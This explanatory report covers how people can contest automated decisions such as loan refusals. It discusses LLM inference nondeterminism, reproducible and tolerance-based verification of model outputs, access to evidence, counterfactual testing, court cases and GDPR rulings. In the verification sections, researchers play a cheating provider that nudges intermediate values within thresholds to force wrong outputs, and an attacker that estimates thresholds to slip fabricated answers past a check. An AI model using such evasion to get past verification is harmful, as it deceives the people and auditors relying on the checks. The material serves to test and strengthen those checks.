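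A cheap first check that carries no penalty, like EigenAI's light audit, would reduce the guesswork. An independent expert with access to the lender's model could repeat the applicant's run for a small fee, and only a mismatch would lead to a formal challenge. The applicant could then show the mismatch to a consumer group or a lawyer, who might put up the deposit for her.

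## What if an honest re-run gives a different answer?

A large model can give different answers to the same input even when everybody is honest, so an expert whose re-run reverses the March refusal has to rule out this explanation before accusing the lender of cheating.

### Why two honest runs differ

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds off the rest, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4 = 8, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

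Real machines keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A graphics chip splits a long sum into parts and works on them at the same time. How it splits the sum depends on the size of the job, and different splits can round differently. A busy server processes several customers' requests in one batch, so the applicant's file might share the chip with seven others in March and with none in September. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the rounding differences spread from layer to layer until they can change the words of the answer.

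Thinking Machines found that a chip's parallel processing is rarely why a language model gives different results when re-run. The common theory is that results vary because whichever part finishes first gets added first. But repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results every time, while changing the batch size changed the result.

Different hardware also rounds differently. In tests reported in *Signed but Steerable* (2026), results from models that turn text into lists of numbers differed by about 0.0000002 between two common processor families. Results from a version that used 8-bit numbers varied by as much as 0.03, depending on which other inputs were processed in the same batch.

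Besides rounding, an honest re-run can differ because language models often choose each word at random, in proportion to its probability, and because outside sources such as a credit bureau may change their replies. A re-run can avoid both problems by reusing the random seed and the replies saved in the decision record.

### From a rounding difference to a different decision

A tiny difference changes the outcome only when two outcomes are nearly tied. Suppose the lender uses a small scoring model, approves anyone who scores 0.6 or more, and finds that re-runs move scores by up to 0.0000001. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is only about a 2% chance that any of the year's 100,000 applicants is that close to the cut-off. If an expert re-runs such a model and the applicant's refusal becomes an approval, rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

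An honest re-run is much more likely to give a different answer with a language model, because the model may choose hundreds of words in a row and each choice affects all the later ones. Thinking Machines gave a large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

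Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens' scores must be for a choice to flip. They ran a small model on 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices. In all 62, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart, as they were in only 4.3% of choices overall.

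The number format also matters. In another of their tests, a 16-bit format common in language models produced 320 flips, and a more precise 16-bit format produced 45. 32-bit numbers produced none, but they required roughly twice the memory and computation.

Small differences can also change whether the final answer is right. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In one pair of runs whose outputs diverged, "know" was more likely than "have" by almost six percentage points in the first run, while "have" was more likely by 0.01 in the second. Using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

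An honest re-run that gives a different answer clears the lender of cheating, but it also gives the applicant a new complaint. It suggests that the decision to refuse her was a near-tie, and that the number of other requests on the server may have decided it.

### Making every run identical

EigenAI avoids the problem by fixing everything that affects the rounding. Each request names the chip type, driver, software and seed, and Alves and colleagues also fix the order of the additions. Most of these additions take place in matrix multiplications. EigenAI runs many of the multiplications with its own code, which combines the partial sums in the same order regardless of which part of the chip finishes first. The team also traced some mismatches to faulty memory, so operators must now turn on error correction.

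Alves and colleagues tested whether re-runs give identical results on two machines with Nvidia's H100 chip. In 10,000 runs over a set of 1,000 prompts, the outputs and the underlying scores matched bit for bit. Changing the batch size by 20% made no difference. When they compared an H100 with an older A100, none of the results matched exactly, although the scores differed by only about 0.0000001. A committee that compares results byte for byte therefore has to use the same type of chip as the operator.

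The fixed order made answers take about 1.8% longer. Thinking Machines used similar methods to make all 1,000 of its Feynman answers identical. Its code was barely optimised, and a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. EigenAI still relies on some closed Nvidia software whose order of additions outsiders can't inspect, and its receipts do not yet include signed logs of calls to outside tools.

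Special code may not be necessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-identical results from ordinary software by fixing five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the software versions
- the way the model is split across several chips
- the batch size at each step

The exception was a component for some compressed models, which really did add numbers in whatever order they arrived.

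The first four rarely change while a service is running, so a provider would usually need to record only one extra number per step. Servers that read new requests and write answers in the same step must also record the lengths of the texts. The contents of the other requests never affected the result, so a lender could make its runs repeatable without keeping other customers' files.

Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. It reproduced bit for bit the intermediate values of a model with 4 billion weights, so an expert might not need the lender's hardware. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the largest models.

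Exact reproduction makes disputes much simpler, because the lender can no longer blame rounding for a mismatch. But the lender has to prepare for it before making the decision. If nobody recorded the batch size in March, an expert in September can try several sizes, but failing to find a match would not prove that the lender cheated.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to prefer their first choice more strongly, to make near-ties less common. On school mathematics problems, this reduced the share of answers that changed with the batch size from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The training may make a service more consistent, but far too many answers still change for an exact comparison to settle a dispute.

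### Accepting small numerical differences

TAO, the system that narrows a dispute to a single operator, allows different chips and accepts results that are close enough. Yao and colleagues calculate the allowed difference in two ways.

The worst-case bound follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, rounding can change the result of one addition by at most a fraction u = 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. If a chip adds n numbers, x_1 to x_n, the total error is at most

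γ × (|x_1| + … + |x_n|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the bound is about 0.024. It holds for any order of addition on any chip that follows the standard, but it is very loose because it allows for every rounding error going in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, a probabilistic version of the bound is about 0.0015 and holds with at least 99.93% probability.

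Real errors cancel out even more than this. To measure them, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of graphics chip and compared the chips' results at every operator. They recorded how the differences were distributed, took the largest values across all inputs and pairs of chips, and set the thresholds at three times those values as a safety margin. For language models, these thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds.

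The researchers then acted as a cheating provider that knows the limits. They made small changes to a run's intermediate values to try to push the model to a chosen wrong output while keeping every operator within its limit. The table gives the highest success rate in any group of targets.

| Limit | BERT-large (classifies text) | ResNet-152 (classifies images) | Qwen3-8B (generates text) |
|---|---|---|---|
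| Strict worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack still failed every time when the researchers made the measured thresholds three times looser, and none of 1,000 honest runs led to a dispute. Measured thresholds clearly protect better, but TAO needs a committee to apply them, whereas a provider can prove that it stayed within the theoretical bound. For some models, though, that bound alone would be a poor test.

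However, the attack results are weaker evidence about near-ties, because the researchers picked the target outputs at random and most scored far below the right one. On Qwen3-8B, even the easiest group of targets started roughly 18 points behind on the model's scoring scale. Within the measured thresholds, the failed attacks narrowed that gap by about 0.8 points on average. If "approve" led "refuse" by only half a point, a lender might be able to reverse the decision without exceeding any threshold.

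Yao and colleagues suggest that the provider commit in advance to a tie-break rule for such cases. When two options have nearly equal scores, the rule would choose between them by another criterion, such as alphabetical order or a public random value. Honest runs on different chips would then usually agree. Alphabetical order would be a poor way to decide on a loan, so a lender could instead commit to approving near-ties or sending them to a person.

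Measured thresholds also depend on the equipment used to measure them. A new chip or software library can push honest results outside the old limits, and the owner then has to measure the thresholds again. Accepting more kinds of equipment tends to loosen the test for everyone.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by re-running a language model with the provider's random seed, which makes more than 98% of the tokens match. For the rest, it measures how far the provider's token was from being chosen in the re-run. It sets the threshold using honest runs on all the equipment it accepts. With one model, the method reliably detected a slight increase in the randomness of the provider's answers when both sides used the same chip, but the increase was hard to detect when two types of chip were accepted.

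Karvonen and colleagues combine the scores of many tokens because a single token rarely gives enough evidence. They needed about 300 tokens to detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Like *IMMACULATE*'s logit distances, the combined scores are useful for auditing a service but help little when the disputed output is the single word "refuse".

### Comparing what the answers mean

Numerical limits don't help when two honest runs phrase the same answer differently, so Alimoğlu compared meanings using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and the distance between two texts is 1 minus the similarity of their lists.

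Alimoğlu generated three answers to each of 30 questions, used half of the questions to choose a threshold of 0.608, and tested it on the other half. There, the threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

A cheat would be unlikely to answer a different question, however, so Alimoğlu next had a model give confident but false answers to the question asked. A challenger re-ran the question five times, measured the distance from the disputed answer to each new one, and compared the median with the cutoff of 0.608. Of the 29 fabricated answers, 27 passed the test. One fabricated answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, but its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115 because both texts were about the same battles.

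More re-runs did not help. With a single re-run, the test passed 26 of the 29 fabricated answers. Repeating the run makes the estimate of the distance more reliable but doesn't make the distance larger. The fabricated answers had a typical distance of 0.240, far below the threshold of 0.608, so further re-runs only confirmed that they were under it.

The threshold was too loose for most questions. Honest re-runs were typically only 0.088 apart, but a single threshold for all questions has to accommodate those on which honest answers vary most. Alimoğlu therefore tried setting a new threshold for each disputed answer:

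1. The challenger re-runs the question five times and measures the distance between every pair of new answers, which gives ten distances.
2. The threshold is the average of these distances plus one standard deviation. If the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.04, the threshold is 0.14.
3. The disputed answer passes if its median distance to the five new answers is no greater than the threshold.

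This rule caught 19 of the 29 fabricated answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. The best single threshold that accepted every honest answer, 0.437, caught only nine fabricated ones. But the rule still missed the reversed battles. It also needs enough re-runs to estimate the normal variation. With three re-runs instead of five, it rejected three of the 15 honest answers. Accepting all 15 with five re-runs is still weak evidence, because with so few cases the true rate of false rejections could be as high as 20%.

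The rule is also harder to evade, because the threshold is set only when the challenger re-runs the question, after the provider has committed to its answer. Alimoğlu built an attacker that used its own re-runs to guess the threshold and then submitted the most promising of four fabrications. The rule caught 11 of 15 such attempts, while the fixed threshold caught none. When the attacker could skip questions it was confident it would fail, the rule caught 6 of 10. Alimoğlu has tested the rule but has not built it into the protocol.

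In a loan dispute, a checker should compare only the wording of an explanation by meaning. That test could easily treat two letters as equivalent when they differ only in whether the applicant owes $24,000 or $42,000. The checker should compare the decision and the figures behind it exactly. The decision record already holds these in separate fields.

### Who sets the tolerance

Suppose the lender's cut-off is 600 points, its record gives the applicant 598, and the expert's re-run gives 601. If the tolerance is five points, the scores count as matching and her challenge fails. If it is one point, they don't match and the lender has to explain why. If the tolerance were chosen after the re-run, each side would choose the one that helped its case.

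The parties therefore have to fix the tolerance before the decision. TAO publishes the thresholds together with the commitment to the model, so nobody can change them during a dispute. Alimoğlu's rule calculates a new threshold each time, so a lender using a rule like it would have to commit to the formula and the number of re-runs.

Even if the lender commits to a tolerance early, that tolerance could be unfairly wide, such as fifty points. In TAO, the model's owner measures and publishes the thresholds, and in the loan example the owner is the lender or its supplier. An expert with access to the model and the same types of chip can repeat the measurements to check whether honest runs vary that much. A regulator could require this test before the lender uses the model, or set the tolerance itself.

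Even someone with no stake in the outcome can set a bad tolerance. On the data used to set Alimoğlu's threshold, 0.608 did better than the tighter 0.437 by only one pair out of 150. On the fabricated answers, the tighter value would have caught nine instead of two without rejecting any honest answer. The calibration data contained no fabricated answers to the same question, so they gave no reason to prefer the tighter value. Whoever sets a tolerance should therefore test it against realistic cheating as well as honest re-runs.

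The lender also has to decide in advance what happens when two scores agree within the tolerance but fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, as 598 and 601 do. A rule that compares only the scores would count this as a match and let the refusal stand. The lender could instead commit to having a person review every application that scores within the tolerance of the cut-off, so that the outcome never depends on a rounding difference alone.

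## What evidence does a person need to challenge a decision?

A re-run of the model can match the record exactly even if the applicant's file was wrong. Suppose the lender shows her every value that entered the model, and the list includes a default, meaning a loan the borrower failed to repay. She has never defaulted, and the loan belonged to another woman with the same name.

Her refusal letter only explained the decision. The list of values is evidence, because she can use it to show that the refusal was a mistake. Stewart argues that rules and research on accountability have focused on explanations, which the organisation writes on the assumption that the decision is settled. To challenge a decision, people must be able to check information that the organisation did not choose to give them.

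Explanations are more useful for planning than for challenging a decision. A common kind is the counterfactual explanation, such as "we would have approved you if your income had been $5,000 higher". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time, from contesting, which aims to reverse a decision already made. Recourse assumes the refusal was correct, so advice to earn more is little use to someone whose file mistakenly contains another woman's default.

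### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart lists five obstacles, each of which can stop a challenge even if the person has overcome the ones before it.

| What is missing | What happens to the applicant | Stewart's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The lender refuses her without saying why | A duty to explain |
| Evidence | She gets reasons but cannot check them | A right to verify, compare and test |
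| A forum | She can prove that the default is not hers, but nobody will hear her | A compulsory appeal process |
| Standards | Whoever hears the appeal can decide it however they like | Published criteria and precedents |
| A remedy | The lender admits the mistake but leaves the refusal in place | A duty to correct the decision |

Most existing rules deal with missing reasons. Stewart concentrates on missing evidence, and tried to find out from past disputes how much it matters.

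### What happened in 168 legal cases

Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, most of them American. Stewart first searched two legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, which returned about 800 results to review, and then added enforcement actions by US regulators and cases documented by journalists, academics and campaign groups. A case was included only if an algorithm played a material part in harming identifiable people and those people or their representatives challenged it through a formal channel.

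Stewart then recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant they had the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. Partial access meant they had only outputs or general patterns. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a favourable judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

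Challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had full or partial access (93%) and 1 of the 11 in which they had none (9%). The case list in Stewart's appendix adds up to slightly different totals, 94 of 101 and 1 of 14, but shows the same contrast. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among challengers with access, the win rate was 94% both for those who had received a detailed explanation and for those who had received none. Challengers lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no access.

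These figures don't establish that access raises the chance of winning from 9% to 93%, and Stewart does not claim that they do. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many disputes without evidence never reach a court. Challengers who get access and find nothing wrong may drop the case, which removes likely defeats from the count. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Defendants facing damaging documents may settle even if they would have won in court.

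The coding may also exaggerate the contrast. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access in 47. This shows Stewart was consistent, but another researcher might have disagreed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Well-argued cases were therefore more likely to be coded as having access. The sample also includes many actions by regulators, which have legal powers and staff that a refused applicant lacks.

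Even with full access, challengers lost all six cases against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

### Testing the model with changed inputs

After proving that the default isn't hers, the applicant must also show that it led to the refusal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) explains why running the model again without the default can be decisive. The lender relies on the model to decide who should get a loan. If the new result is an approval, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. If it is another refusal, the default did not decide her case, and she needs another argument.

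She therefore needs to see the input values and have the model run on corrected ones. Freiesleben and colleagues call the second what-if access, and propose letting people choose a limited number of inputs to try.

Stewart proposes a similar right in more detail. Anyone who receives an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to ask to use a test version of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see each one's score, margin of uncertainty and rank among other applicants, but not the model's internals. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the adjudicator would presume in the person's favour.

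Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring system rejects because her score of 0.42 is below the cut-off of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. When she instead changes only her name, it rises to 0.58. Neither test proves unlawful discrimination, but the employer would now have to justify the difference.

A test would give grounds for appeal in any of four situations:

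- The change reverses the outcome.
- It moves the person's rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves the rank by more than 5 points when the person is within 10 points of the cut-off.
- At least three changes all fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Stewart chose these limits as illustrations. Informal tests suggested that rewording an application without changing its meaning typically moves the rank by 2 to 5 points, so the 5-point limit leaves almost no room for noise. A regulator would have to measure each system's normal variation, just as it would to set the tolerance for a re-run.

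For the applicant, who complains six months after her refusal, the 30 days would have to start when she could first see her file.

### Why one counterfactual is seldom enough

A lender could claim that its letter already contains a test, because a counterfactual explanation also describes a changed input and a changed result. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a statement proves little. They trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and looked for the smallest single change that would turn a refusal into an approval. One applicant was refused after asking for 1,344, but the model would have approved a larger request of 1,382.

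This looks absurd because asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower. At least one of the two decisions is probably wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which. Refusing the loan of 1,344 may have been correct, and approving the slightly larger one a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to two other popular methods. LIME estimates which way each input pushes the score for people similar to the applicant, and Anchors searches for a few input values that are almost enough to determine the outcome. When their results conflict with a sound rule of thumb, they show only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case.

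Huang and Grote are more favourable to counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They ask whether the information is enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is enough to overturn the decision. The loan of 1,382 would meet only the first standard. Some counterfactuals are much stronger. If a job applicant learns that the system would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white candidate, that alone may justify demanding that the employer reverse the rejection.

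An employer is unlikely to volunteer a counterfactual that would help someone challenge its decision. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and an organisation can mention a harmless one, such as that an extra year of experience would have changed the outcome. Huang and Grote therefore want the person affected to choose the questions and to have several attempts.

Even then, a search for discrimination can use up the attempts quickly. A system might treat a woman and a Black man fairly but reject a Black woman, so testing one characteristic at a time could miss the discrimination. Testing every combination of k characteristics, with one alternative value for each, takes 2^k − 1 queries. Four characteristics need 15 queries, which is within Stewart's limit of 50, but six need 63.

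Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find wrong data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. It is simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The default in the loan example can be checked the same way, so the applicant should see her file before she uses any queries.

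### When equally good models disagree

An applicant may think the model is wrong about her even if her file is correct. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for particular people. This differs from the rounding problem, in which the same model gives two answers.

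Freiesleben and colleagues propose that the lender train a set of such models and tell the applicant how they split. Imagine that 60 out of 100 refuse her and 40 approve her. If her data justify an approval under the lender's own policy, 60 of the models are wrong about her. If they justify a refusal, 40 are wrong. Either way, the training process produces a model that is wrong about her at least 40% of the time:

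P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

This describes how the lender builds models. It doesn't show that her refusal was wrong, because the model in use may be one of the 60 that got it right. But unless the lender has a good reason to prefer that model, a random seed or some other arbitrary choice may have decided her case, which is a strong argument for having a person review it.

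The lender must pick the models at random and without regard to her file. Otherwise, it could choose models that agree with the refusal. Even agreement among randomly chosen models would not prove the refusal right, because the formula assumes correct inputs. If her file wrongly lists another woman's default, a hundred models given that file may all refuse her.

### Information the model never used

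A lender's model uses a fixed list of inputs, which may not include a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to submit such facts after a decision. They support this with a proof that giving an ideal predictor more information does not increase its mistakes on average.

The proof assumes that the extra information is available for everyone, so it is weaker support than it seems. An applicant will send the new contract but not the letter warning of redundancies. The lender also has no model for calculating how much the contract should count. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the result will often be a negotiation, and think it is most worthwhile when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person.

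People may also not know which of their circumstances matter. Huang and Grote describe a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets often contain too little iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply. To challenge the prediction, the patient has to understand how the diet and the disease affect iron levels. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the field and have seen earlier challenges.

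### How courts decide who may look inside

Two American courts reached opposite conclusions about access to TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples containing material from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA result is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not.

California prosecutors used the TrueAllele program against Martell Chubbs, whom they charged with a murder committed in 1977. The defence expert testified that examining the program's source code was the only satisfactory way to assess the analysis, according to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*. The trial judge ordered disclosure of the code, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2015. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, explains that the court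 thought the expert already understood the method, and that patents, articles and validation studies supplied enough detail. Chubbs pleaded no contest the year after the ruling.

A general description of a method leaves much unspecified. Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele, compares nine ways of analysing the Chubbs data in a set of slides. The likelihood ratios range from ten thousand to more than a quintillion, a difference of about 14 powers of ten. All nine support the prosecution, and some of the gap reflects different methods rather than mistakes. But a court that hears only one of these numbers cannot tell how much it depends on the program.

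The Associated Press (2021) reported that New Jersey prosecutors relied on TrueAllele to link a defendant named Pickett to a gun and a ski mask from a fatal shooting. The trial judge refused access to the code, but the appeals court reversed that decision. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) notes that an independent expert could then examine the code before the hearing on whether the evidence was admissible. The appeals court was sceptical of the validation studies because Mark Perlin, co-founder of the company behind TrueAllele, had written six of the seven.

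Pickett's lawyers, unlike Chubbs's, could also point to a specific kind of hidden flaw. Experts had earlier audited FST, another program that uses the same general method, and found an undocumented rule in its code that discarded some weakly informative parts of the DNA. Later work showed that this could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Both courts wanted a specific reason for opening the code. Ankney's *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code* describes the New Jersey requirement as a showing of "particularized need", and the Cybergenetics slides use nearly the same words for the rule in Chubbs. California courts again refused access in at least one later case, Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018), which concerned STRmix, a rival program.

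In *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016), a judge had considered a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing the defendant, Loomis. Loomis could see the score and check the answers and criminal history that went into it, but not how the program weighed them. The court held that this access, together with published validation studies, was enough. It also required future sentencing reports to warn judges about the score's limits, including the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin.

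Loomis had roughly what the loan applicant gets when she sees her file. He could have spotted someone else's conviction if it had been entered on his record. But Cen and colleagues point out that one person's inputs and score cannot show whether the result came from his own circumstances, from the treatment of a whole group, or from a model built for a different population. Stewart counts Loomis's case as one with no access, although Loomis saw his output and inputs, which is more than the study's definition of partial access requires. Counting it as partial access would add a defeat to the cases with evidence.

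### Evidence needed to ask for evidence

Suppose the applicant suspects that the lender's model penalises people from her neighbourhood, and asks to test it. The lender answers that she has given no reason to think so. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because people can't justify access without evidence that only access would provide. Pickett's lawyers avoided this problem because somebody had already looked inside a similar program, but few applicants challenging a lender's private model will have that advantage.

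Organisations can also deny that the software decided anything. Canadian immigration officers used a tool called Chinook, which displayed each visa application in condensed form and offered standard reasons for refusal. When an applicant challenged a refusal in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the government described Chinook as a way of organising information. The court did not order disclosure of the officers' working notes or the tool's risk indicator, and officers had deleted the spreadsheets daily. A lender could claim that a loan officer made the decision and merely glanced at the score. Stewart argues that the lender should still have to explain a large change in a test, because the score's behaviour matters if it influenced the officer. A lender that says the score had no influence should explain why it uses one.

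Cen and colleagues propose a test in three parts for deciding when a court should order access.

To decide whether access is necessary and useful, the court compares what each side has, including models, data, documents, logs, expertise, computing power and software tools. It refuses access if the applicant can already prove her claim, or if she could not prove it even with everything the lender has.

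**Is the request proportionate?** The court first identifies the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. It then grants the request only if

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access.

The benefit is what the applicant would have to spend to get equivalent access herself. The risk is the lender's expected loss from a leak, which depends on how much the leak would cost and how likely it is.

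The lender may offer a safer form of access instead, if that serves the same purpose and does not lower the ratio. It may also refuse all access and let the court assume that the evidence would have hurt the lender's case.

To illustrate the second part with invented figures, suppose the minimum is a set of test queries that would cost the applicant $20,000 to imitate and would expose the lender to an expected loss of $1,000, a ratio of 20. She asks for a copy of the whole model, which would cost $2 million to recreate. A leak would cost the lender $10 million and has a 5% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $500,000 and the ratio is only 4, which means the request fails. If having an expert examine the model at the lender's office instead cut the chance of a leak to 0.5%, the ratio would be 40 and the request would pass.

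The formula measures the benefit of access by the price of recreating it, which may have little to do with how much the access would help her case. A more expensive model therefore looks more beneficial to inspect. Cen and colleagues leave out the chance of proving the claim because nobody can know it beforehand. But the first part of their test depends on whether she could prove her claim with the lender's level of access, which is nearly as hard to know, so their solution is still partly circular.

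Their third part relies on the idea that different forms of access can often replace one another. A lender that will not hand over its code might offer design documents, internal test results or supervised queries. Courts then have options between full disclosure and none. However, the FST audit shows where substitution fails. The documentation did not show the hidden rule, so more documents of the same kind would not have revealed it.

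Even when a person is given access to evidence, that access may be hard to use. When *The New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI let them search its training data on two virtual machines. The *Times* had spent more than 150 hours searching when the newspapers' programs and results on one machine were lost. Each side blamed the other. OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching itself.

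### Gaming, cost and secrecy

Lenders have reason to resist these proposals, because applicants could use test queries to learn what to write on their next application. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical model. Civil rights groups have also sent matched pairs of testers to landlords since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted.

The limit on queries protects the model as a whole better than it protects any single cut-off. If everything else stays fixed, an applicant can use five queries to find which of 32 income bands contains the threshold. The applicant could then claim an income that passes, so the lender would still need to check payslips. Stewart acknowledges that groups could pool their queries, and would watch for matching patterns. For fraud detection, where people have more to gain from evading the system, Stewart would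 let only licensed representatives run the tests.

The lender could cheat too, by providing a test version that gives fairer answers than the real one. Stewart compares this to cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests, and suggests unannounced inspections. If the lender has published a commitment to its model, an expert with access can also re-run some of the test queries on the committed version and compare the answers.

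Stewart argues from existing credit disputes that testing would be affordable. About 4% of US consumers who use credit dispute their records each year, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. At that rate, the lender would get 4,000 requests from its 100,000 applicants and pay $20,000 to $40,000. These figures are for correcting records, so they exclude the cost of the case workers that Huang and Grote consider necessary and the extra models that Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to train. Huang and Grote do not say how much expense is reasonable. Freiesleben and colleagues put the burden on the lender, and question whether it should automate a decision if it cannot support people who want to contest it.

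The need to keep a model secret limits testing, because someone with enough of its answers can build a copy. Huang and Grote accept that this requires a cap on queries, even though each extra query improves an applicant's chance of finding a mistake. Cen and colleagues would not let a lender refuse access just by calling its model confidential. The lender would have to estimate how likely a leak is and what it would cost, and the court would weigh that estimate against the applicant's need for the evidence.

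## What does the law require the decision-maker to disclose?

Most laws on automated decisions entitle a refused applicant to reasons. Some also entitle her to the data behind the decision, or to an account of how much each factor counted. In much of Europe, her rights depend partly on whether a human took any real part in the decision.

### Decisions that no person takes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the loan applicant lived in the EU, Article 15 would entitle her to the debt figure in her file, whether a model or a loan officer had refused her. Article 16 would entitle her to have a wrong figure corrected. The lender would normally have a month to answer.

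To learn how the model used that figure, she needs Article 15(1)(h), which covers "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. That provision refers to Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

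Organisations must give this information "at least in those cases", which leaves open whether they must sometimes give it in others. Courts have read the phrase narrowly. In a ruling reproduced by gesetzefinden.at (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court treats an Article 22 decision as a precondition for the right to this information.

A lender might therefore try to escape both articles by having an employee sign whatever the model recommends. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, this counts as human involvement only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the result. But the applicant has little way of finding out how closely anyone looked at her file.

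Credit bureaus raise a related problem, because they calculate a score and leave the decision to somebody else. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks in Germany referred refused customers to the bureau, which replied that the bank had decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The bureau, which knows how it calculated the score, must then explain it.

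### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what the explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

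CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it based her score on certain socio-demographic data, weighted equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this explanation insufficient because CK still could not understand how the company had arrived at her score, as the extracts on datenrecht.ch show. But the court did not specify what the company had to disclose, and CK had to go to another court, in Vienna, to enforce the ruling. That court referred the question to the Court of Justice in February 2022, according to the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour.

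The Court of Justice reasoned that people have a right of access so that they can check whether their data are correct and contest an automated decision effectively. The company must therefore describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used, and how, according to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

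The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Handing over a formula or listing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither gives most people an explanation they can follow. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that its method is too complex to explain.

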